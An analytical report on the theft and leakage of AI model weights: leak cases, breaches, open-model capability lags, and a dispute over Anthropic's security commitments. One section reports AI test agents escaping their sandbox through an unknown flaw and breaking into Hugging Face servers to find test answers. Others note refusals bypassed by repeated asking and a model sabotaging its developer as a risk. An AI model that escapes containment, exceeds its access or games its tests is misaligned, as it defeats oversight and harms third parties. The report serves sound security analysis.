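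### What an old copy still offers a model builder

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is one way to build a model cheaply. Anyone with an account can try it by sending queries. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that distillation explains much of the progress of Chinese developers, though several of them deny it. Developers of closed models now make distillation harder by hiding the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Someone who has the weights can generate as much of that reasoning as their computers allow, and read all of it.

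An older copy's value as a source of training data probably fades about as fast as its lead over open models. There is little point in training on o3's reasoning when Kimi K2.6 scores higher and anyone running it can read everything it writes. The exception would be a skill at which the old closed model still beats every open one.

Other uses of an old copy may last longer. The weights can reveal much about the model's design, and a competitor with copies from several generations could see what the developer changed. If the developer trained a newer model from the old one, the old copy might also help a thief rebuild the newer model's scrambled weights, as a public model did for Zhou and colleagues.

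A thief could also use an old copy to search in private for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then try them on its successor. Their success would depend on how much the developer had changed between the two models. If a customer has fine-tuned its copy on confidential records, the weights may also contain some of them word for word, and the release of a better model doesn't make those records less confidential.

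### Why harm does not fade with rank

A stolen copy of a model keeps its abilities indefinitely, so one that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed.

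The thief's alternatives to the stolen copy change over time. The theft adds risk only if the copy helps with something the thief couldn't have done without it. A closed model behind an API is a poor substitute because it may refuse requests and the developer may close the account, so the relevant comparison is with open models. Their safeguards offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

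The most direct measurements concern cyberattacks and come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The testers gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated networks. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On the separate tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

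AISI regards this lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good without safeguards, and a theft soon after release shortens that time. If a free model catches up L months after release and the theft happens after m months, the thief gets a head start of L − m months. On AISI's simulated networks, someone who stole Opus 4.5 a month after its release would have had about six months before GLM-5.2 caught up, while someone who stole it in autumn 2026 would have had no head start.

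An older model can still be dangerous even though stealing it no longer adds much to the danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to do this doesn't need to steal a closed model of similar ability. An attacker also gains nothing by stealing a model that has already leaked, like Mistral's Miqu.

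Some harmful abilities may lose value faster than others. Defenders can use newer models to help patch the software flaws that an old model can exploit. Vaccines and medicines take much longer to develop than patches, so help with biological weapons probably remains dangerous for longer. It is also less clear when free models catch up in biology, because AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities.

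### Narrow strengths behind the averages

An older copy can trail open models on average and still be far better than any of them at one dangerous task. This is a serious objection to using general lags as a measure of safety, and there is evidence for it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when Moonshot released it. But The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it on attacking computer systems. In one test, which used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the American models averaged 76.2%, while K3 failed at the hardest levels. CAISI had already judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

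Epoch has also built an index for cyber ability alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that index and found a longer lag than Epoch had found for general ability.

| Ability | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
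| Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | Open models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Narrow tests don't always favour the closed models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) scored models on each stage of a security benchmark, including writing a rule to detect an attack. The best open and closed models were within 0.04 of each other at every stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. At two stages, which group had the higher median depended on the scoring method, so small differences on such tests mean little.

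To judge the risk of harm from an old copy, a developer should therefore look at the longest lag among the model's dangerous abilities, not the average. It can treat the copy as harmless only when freely available models match it on every one of those abilities, and for some of them nobody has published a comparison. A variant that a customer has fine-tuned for specialised work is even harder to judge, because public tests don't cover what the customer trained it to do.

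### Retired models that still exist

Holders often keep models long after free ones have caught up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the free model Kimi K2.6 passed it on Epoch's index five months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as January 2027, 14 months after release. For most of those 14 months, its weights will have offered a thief no general lead over free models, though they may have kept some narrow strengths.

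Retiring a model only makes requests to it fail, and only on the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own retirement schedules, so a partner may still be running a model that Anthropic has withdrawn.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on older models and the possibility of offering them again. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Those companies may also keep their old weights,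 but they had not publicly promised to.

None of these documents covers the copies that partners hold, including whether Amazon or Google must delete a model's weights when they stop offering it, how soon they must do so, or whether anyone checks. A business customer with a model on its own server has even less reason to delete old copies, and a forgotten backup costs it almost nothing to store.

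Preserving old weights can be reasonable if the archive is well protected, since nobody has to run the models and the files can stay encrypted and offline. But small risks add up. An archive with a 0.1% chance of losing a copy each year has about a 3% chance of losing one within 30 years.

A developer that runs its own key service can encrypt each partner's copy under a separate key and destroy that key when the partner stops offering the model. Any encrypted files that remain, including forgotten backups, then become useless, while the developer's own archive stays readable. This would not help if someone had already copied the decrypted weights, and the developer would still need to know about every copy of the key to destroy them all.

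## Leaks, breaches and what the record shows

At least two language models have leaked through outsiders who had received a copy from the developer. The record is too short to estimate the yearly risks that the theory requires, but it shows which kinds of holder have lost weights so far, what the lost copies were worth, and how little a developer can do after a leak.

### Copies that recipients let out

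Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights only with researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups and companies whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. Meta did not publicly name the source, who was presumably an approved applicant or someone close to one.

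The leaked models were very useful to hobbyists but much less useful to a leading AI company. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests, so the leaked models were probably the best anyone could download at the time. But GPT-3 was almost three years old, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

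LLaMA was also a base model, but researchers at Stanford soon trained its smallest version to follow instructions for under $600, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They published the recipe, which anyone could follow and which worked just as well on a leaked copy. In the same month, a programmer released free software that ran quantized versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the weights stayed easy to find. In July 2023, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, free to download. One Hugging Face user later claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak. The claim is hard to judge because Meta had already published the weights of other language models.

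Small individual risks add up among approved researchers as they do among a developer's staff. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%.

The second case involved far fewer recipients. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, said it had given an early model to a few selected customers. According to VentureBeat, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, around 28 January 2024. An anonymous 4chan user posted a link the same day. People noticed that the model expected its input in the same format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because it was known for releasing models with little or no announcement.

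Mensch then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 and finished its main training the day it released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so it was about four months old when it leaked.

The leaked copy was still useful despite its age and quantization. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, and in one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. These tests are rough because enthusiasts ran them within days of the leak, but the results agree with the laboratory finding that well-made quantized copies lose little performance.

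Users also had a version in the ordinary, unquantized format within days. Converting the file does not restore the lost precision, but it makes further training easier. Mistral had started from Llama 2, whose design was public, so existing software could run the model.

Mistral did little in public about the leak. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder reported that Mistral had no apparent plan to have the files removed. A user asked for their removal in a discussion on the page titled *Ethical issue(s)*, and others replied that they would upload the model again or share it by torrent. Hugging Face could have deleted the files from its site, but not the copies these users held.

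Tracing the leak seems to have been easier. Within days, Mensch said what kind of partner was responsible, and he mentioned the watermark in the same message. The watermark may have identified the customer, but he did not say so, and the customer may have admitted the leak. It isn't known whether Mistral penalised the customer privately.

As far as anyone can tell, both leakers already had access to a copy of the weights and gave it away, unlike the attacker in the target-choice model. Strong defences against outsiders do nothing to stop someone who already has access.

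### A loss from the developer's own repositories

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. In October 2022, days after the image generator launched, NovelAI's developer announced that an intruder had got into its account on the code-hosting site GitHub and into what it called secondary repositories. The developer mentioned proprietary software and source code, but the files that spread by torrent also included the image models' weights.

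No customer or tester was involved, so the loss seems to have been on NovelAI's own side. That is uncertain, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and the announcement did not explain how the intruder got in. NovelAI was the weak holder if the intruder used a password or key taken from its staff, but it was the victim of a partner if a company that stored the files was at fault.

The models were far smaller than frontier language models, and anyone with a good graphics card could run them at home. NovelAI had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion, which was already free, so the thieves gained only the extra training that specialised it in anime-style pictures. That training was evidently useful, because hobbyists blended the leaked weights into many later models, which spread far more widely than the original.

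NovelAI's case shows that a developer can lose its weights even if it shares them with nobody. It also shows the danger of storing code and weights where one break-in can reach both.

### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered the model to about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their own software first.

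Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and an anonymous source, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. According to extracts in Slashdot's post of the same name, one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of them for that purpose. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training services to several AI developers.

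Three outside parties were therefore involved (the contractor, its worker and Mercor), and none was among the 40 companies. If the account is right, Anthropic shared the blame, because its system let the worker's existing permission open a model the worker should not have had access to. The source said the group could also use other unreleased models.

The group got answers from the model but not its weights. On 22 April, Anthropic told PYMNTS that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or any effect on its own systems. Nobody reported a theft of weights. Anthropic could end the access by changing a permission, but Meta and Mistral could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

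Even temporary access is valuable to an attacker. The group said it avoided prompts about cybersecurity and built simple websites instead, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. A group with worse intentions could have used the model to look for flaws in other companies' software, but only on Anthropic's machines, where each request leaves a record.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that the leak "was bound to happen". He said thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and each additional person made a leak more likely. This applies the accumulation claim to access, and the arithmetic supports it. But this case is poor evidence for the claim, because the leak did not come from the 40 companies and a shorter list would not have prevented it.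 Lindner also said China must already have the model, but that was a guess.

### Hugging Face, where many companies keep their models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the website where Miqu had appeared. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had turned down their tendency to refuse such tasks. The test environment could reach the outside world only through third-party software that fetched programming packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that software and used it to get onto the internet. They then went to Hugging Face because it might hold the solutions to the test.

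According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, Hugging Face holds millions of models. Most are public, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them. But companies also pay to keep private models there, which makes Hugging Face an authorized holder of their weights. A single break-in might expose the weights of thousands of these companies at once, which makes it a good example of a shared cause of loss. The developers of the strongest closed models probably don't keep their best weights there.

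International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run the live service. They also reached the production database, and Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. ITPro does not report whether the agents opened any private model files.

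These agents were after test answers, and the case does not count as a loss of weights. But they could run code on a storage service's servers and had some of its users' credentials, which put them at least close to the private files. An intruder after weights would have started from the same position.

The agents also got into hundreds of stored secrets at OpenAI, according to International Business Times. Such secrets are typically the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. If some of them opened storage that held weights, the developer itself would have been the weakest holder. The danger depends on how strictly OpenAI separates its weights from everything else.

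The aftermath shows how hard it can be to identify a thief. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring and worked out that an autonomous system had caused it, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to say that the agents were its own (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). OpenAI eventually had good reasons to come forward. If the intruder had been a foreign intelligence agency, it would have had none, and Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

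### Intrusions into the developers themselves

Outsiders got into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 as well, but they were security researchers who meant to report what they found. In October, the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its own AI agents had reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models in less than 12 hours. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), the agents got in through flaws in software that Anthropic and thousands of other companies use for sales and staff administration.

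In Anthropic's version, as Inc. Russia summarised it, the researchers spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside suppliers' tools. An attacker who compared expected gains would do the same after learning that the direct route was hard. The suppliers' tools led to less valuable material, however. Anthropic said that nobody had reached customers' conversations with Claude, its code or its weights.

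Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells security services and benefits from a frightening report, while Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

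A sales-software supplier has no weights, so it would not appear on any list of authorized holders or count as a new holder in the formula for combining risks. It raises the developer's own risk, even if the developer shares its weights with nobody. Counting holders therefore misses some third parties that affect the risk.

An unnamed US official quoted in the same reports thought that if such a young company could get in, Chinese organisations would have little difficulty. This is a fair point about sales and staff systems, but a much weaker one about the weights, which developers guard more strictly than the rest of the company. A friendly intruder who stops at salary data hasn't tested that protection. Messages about unreleased models might still help a later attacker work out where to look.

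Researchers at Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in July. Infobae reports that the three of them started with a booby-trapped image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI models, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The attack's time and cost were well within the limits of RAND's OC2 class, although it involved three people instead of one.

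NovelAI's intruder took both code and weights. The researchers reached OpenAI's code, but Infobae reports that none of the recent intrusions touched a model, which suggests that OpenAI keeps its code and models separate. Both companies pay outsiders to look for such flaws, so these cases became known in a way that a real theft would not.

Also in October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a television in the executives' meeting room. The accusation concerns conversations, not weights, and remains unproven. If true, it would be a clear case of misconduct by an insider at a developer, who starts with access that most partners' staff don't have.

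### Why nobody has confirmed a theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, found that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This seems at odds with the LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI cases, but the statement probably has a narrower meaning. The sources of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks seem to have had legitimate access to the files and broken the conditions, which most people would call a leak, not a theft. An intruder did break into NovelAI, but the developer's announcement mentioned software and source code, and the models generated images for a small company's subscribers.

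For security purposes the distinction matters less. All three were compromises, because outsiders ended up with usable copies.

| Case | Where control failed | What outsiders obtained | Usable copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Developer, possibly its storage provider | Source code and image-model weights | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | Full weights | Yes |
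| Miqu, 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Quantized weights of an older model | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Worker at a contractor | Answers from the model | No, on present evidence |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Storage provider for many companies | Internal datasets and user credentials | None reported |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (Hacktron) | Developer | Access to internal code | None reported |
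| Anthropic, October 2026 (Cathedral) | Developer, through software suppliers | Office, sales and staff data | No, according to Anthropic |

Two of the three compromises went through recipients, and one seems to have happened at the developer. Sharing weights therefore carries some risk even when recipients are carefully selected, but partners are not the only danger. None of the three models was the strongest of its time, and none came from a developer that claimed strict security for its weights.

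None of the 2026 cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights. The intruders got closer to the developers than in earlier years, or at least the public learned more about it. Bengio and colleagues had already noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft was running OpenAI's models for its cloud customers by then, so it very probably held frontier weights. Email systems are far removed from the machines that run models, but a state agency that wanted the weights might well start there.

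### Third parties in ordinary breaches

Other industries have far more recorded breaches. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covered about 12,000 confirmed breaches and found that a third party was involved in 30% of them, up from 15% the year before.

Verizon's 30% figure includes break-ins at partners that held the victim's data, but also breaches through flaws in software that the victim bought and ran on its own machines. The Cathedral case would count, although no partner held Anthropic's weights. The figure therefore doesn't show that 30% of shared data leaked or that partners caused 30% of losses, as people sometimes suggest. Part of the jump from 15% may reflect a few large incidents in which attackers used stolen passwords to rob many customers of a single service.

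Verizon's figure provides a check on the invented numbers in the five-holder example, where partners accounted for 10.5 of the 11.5 percentage points of risk, or about 91%. If thefts of weights followed Verizon's pattern instead, and the developer's own risk was 1% a year, partners would add only about 0.4 points, for a total of 1.4%, and most of the risk would come from the developer itself.

There are two good reasons not to rely on this comparison. Most companies in Verizon's data store most of their information themselves, so most of their losses come from their own systems. A developer becomes less like them as it places complete copies of a model with more outside companies. Verizon's data also covers mainly ordinary crime, such as theft for ransom, and few of those attackers would know what to do with a frontier model.

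An Australian case comes closer to what developers fear. In its 2017 *Threat Report*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, described an intruder who compromised a small company with links to national security projects, kept access for an extended period and stole a significant amount of data. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, gave further details at a conference that October. The company was an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, one of whom looked after all its computers. The intruder took about 30 GB of data, including technical information on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft and several Australian naval ships.

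The intruder got in through a known flaw that the firm had left unpatched for a year. The firm had also left default passwords on a system open to the internet. The government said the data were commercially sensitive but not classified, and it did not publicly identify the intruder.

This breach fits the weakest-holder claim almost exactly. The aircraft's makers and the governments that buy them spend vast sums on security, and the intruder took some of their information from a firm with one IT employee. But the firm had only what its own work required. Its 30 GB was a small part of what the main contractors hold, and nobody could build the aircraft from it. Defence companies deliberately divide their secrets this way. A model developer can't easily do the same, because a business customer that runs a model on its own server has all of the weights, however small a customer it is.

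The case also shows how long a theft can go unnoticed. The intruder got in around July 2016, and the authorities learned of it that November, when another organisation alerted them. A customer with a similar IT department and a copy of a model would probably take at least as long to notice an intruder, who could copy the model in far less time.

### How far the record can be stretched

These cases show that recipients do lose control of weights. The rate is unknown because nobody has published how many holders kept theirs safe.

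The leak rate among Mistral's customers is hard to estimate. If Mistral gave the model to five customers, one in five leaked it within four months, which is alarming. If "a few" customers meant 50, the rate was one in 50. Even an exact figure would mislead, since people study Mistral's customers because one of them leaked a model. Many other developers have given weights to partners without any known loss, and those partners don't appear in the news.

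Undetected thefts distort the count in the other direction. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became famous because the leakers posted the weights on public websites, but a thief who wants an advantage keeps quiet. The earlier estimate, a 5% chance that 25 holders with a 4% yearly risk each go three years without a theft, assumed that every theft becomes public. If only one in four does, the same holders would still suffer three thefts on average, but the chance that none became public would be about 47%. We could therefore learn little from a clean three-year public record about whether the true yearly risk is 4% or 1%.

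The record is also not a representative sample of attackers. It contains enthusiasts who wanted to share or try a model, researchers working for rewards, and software agents looking for the answers to a test. It contains no known attempt on weights by an attacker in RAND's OC5 class, the top operations of leading states. Such states may not have tried, may have failed, or may have succeeded unnoticed, and the public cases would look the same each way. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so it is unwise to assume that these states tried and failed.

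Developers may not know if their weights have been stolen. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. An agency that discovered a foreign service using stolen weights might keep this secret to protect its source, so the developer and the holder who lost the copy might not find out.

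## Published commitments: when a developer's security tier stops describing the protection

Because thefts can stay hidden, outsiders have to judge the security of closed weights largely from what developers publish about it. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2025, Habryka and two senior people at Anthropic argued publicly, mainly over one footnote, about whether the security tier in Anthropic's framework still held for weights on other companies' machines.

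### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, required the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use weapons such as biological ones, or could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights".

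Anthropic's standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that attack widely with known methods. It left out state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. Anthropic excluded these groups because, it said, further testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm.

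A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic committed to guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, and it defined these terms by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time.

Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It justified the wider exclusion by the harms that ASL-3 addressed. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. It said the risk from automated research came mostly from a model sabotaging its own developer, which requires no theft.

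ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but they cover different attackers. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with real access, so SL3 should stop many of the people whom Anthropic left out of ASL-3.

Anthropic also set itself four criteria for meeting the standard: map the threats, put in place controls that followed recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how its models would meet the other criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner’s environment". The last was a promise to write an explanation, and Anthropic committed to publishing only summaries of its reports. But the wording didn't allow a lower standard at partners, so on paper the tier covered every copy of the weights.

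### Habryka's argument

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* rests on the presence of corporate espionage teams in the list of attackers. Habryka argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams and did not exempt those of its own partners.
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
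3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team practically unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or by redirecting the setup of a new server to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore not highly protected against a group on its own list, and was probably breaking its policy.

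Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised something in its policy that it could not deliver in practice, which would make the rest of the policy harder to rely on too. He did not call the choice reckless.

On the third step, Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these data centres or tamper-proof records of who entered them. Even with both, he argued, Anthropic could hardly check whether a partner was telling the truth about where its servers were and which ones the cameras covered.

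The fourth step drew the most technical objections. One commenter pointed out that AWS designs its servers so that no employee, however senior, can get into them, and that the security consultancy NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such designs, and that Anthropic's own white paper on confidential computing recommended protections that most data centres did not yet have.

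Attacks on protected processors made public in 2025 support his claim, as does the fact that processor makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop. But nobody has publicly extracted a frontier model this way, so "without too much difficulty" goes further than the evidence.

Habryka thought a theft of this kind unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. If such an attempt had a 50% chance of success, the 6% estimate would imply about a 3% yearly chance of losing the weights, equal to the combined risk from three of the careful cloud companies in the earlier hypothetical example. These are one person's guesses, but a 3% risk would be too large to leave out of a total.

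In a Twitter exchange, he explained how an attempt could look profitable. In the example, 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and its chance of getting caught is below 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft pays if exposure would cost the company less than 30% of its value. At a 30% chance, exposure would have to cost less than 10%.

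His critic answered that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that no company would treat this as a business calculation. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. The critic's point about prison is strong, because the executives would bear that penalty themselves while most of the gain went to shareholders. But the Volkswagen case shows that managers of large companies sometimes take such risks.

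In a postscript, Habryka separately guessed that many attackers without state-level abilities could now reach Claude's weights, since he understood Microsoft's data centres to be considerably less secure than Amazon's or Google's. This would be a much plainer breach of the policy, because ordinary criminals are clearly on Anthropic's list. He said he was not at all confident about this, and his only evidence was Microsoft's general reputation.

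### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the company deployed models, including the clouds. He said it had made no exceptions and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships. He also said that Anthropic would eventually "do so" for ASL-4 and above, which may mean it planned to treat clouds differently for more dangerous models.

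Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. If so, he said, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 2025 footnote excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Clinton also made some comments off the record, but he did not publicly claim that an executive would fail to extract the weights.

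Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the same footnote put the threat out of scope, separately from Clinton's point about security at the cloud companies. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. His main worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat, and he did not think a theft by a cloud company would add much to it.

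Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka understood the word to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some security background, and reported that no one outside Anthropic read it differently. Karnofsky thought that a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supported a wider meaning. In his view, people with authorized access pose similar problems whoever employs them.

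The text supports Habryka's reading. The footnote depends on the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who might manage a theft. Its baseline standard, ASL-2, also treats supplier security separately from workforce security. Karnofsky's reading fits the purpose of the standard better, since a cloud executive who stole Claude for commercial advantage would not be trying to build a biological weapon. But readers outside the company can rely only on the text.

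Habryka estimated that the wider definition took in 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the risk would be about 26% a year for 3,000 people, compared with 1% for 100. Karnofsky disputed the estimate. He did not believe that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought that any who did were fewer than those inside Anthropic.

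This reply revealed a second ambiguity. Anthropic's footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which would describe many data-centre staff, while Karnofsky had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way. He counted partners' employees who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights among the attackers the standard covered. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details.

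| Person at a cloud company | Habryka's reading | The footnote as written, applied to partners | Karnofsky's clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has authorized access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Can reach the machines but has no authorized access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Cannot reach the machines | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Executive who could order staff to help | Covered | Excluded if the executive can get access to the machines | Depends on whether the executive has authorized access |

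The first replies from Clinton and Karnofsky are consistent with each other, because Anthropic could apply the same standard at every site, as Clinton said, while that standard did not cover the people Habryka feared. If Clinton's account is accurate, his first reply also answers the postscript about Microsoft.

Karnofsky's clarification is harder to reconcile with his first reply. If a cloud executive has no authorized access to the weights, Anthropic has to withstand both the executive and the technicians who follow the executive's orders. If the executive has authorized access, the threat is out of scope, but then Anthropic has authorized senior people at rival AI developers to access its weights. Habryka suspected that the executives were authorized and found this bizarre. Karnofsky said that some of Habryka's inferences did not reflect what he had meant, but he did not go through them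 all. He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident.

By the end, Anthropic's case depended on how well its partners' controls would stop their own staff from taking the weights. Karnofsky guessed that unauthorized staff would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, and Habryka guessed otherwise. An outsider cannot settle this without knowing who at each partner has authorized access, which protections run on the machines that serve Claude, and what the partner has agreed to.

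The policy's own checks would not have settled the question either. Anthropic promised to commission a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its defences worked. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would act on the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. Habryka therefore did not prove a violation, and Anthropic did not show that it was complying.

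### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would press for clearer or revised text in the next version. He also said he had come to doubt that such a detailed policy was a good idea. He then led the development of version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026 without the disputed passages.

Habryka had suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major computing providers, use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the word. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) does none of these. It no longer lists the attackers the company promises to withstand, and it uses "insiders" in a recommendation to the whole industry, still without defining the word.

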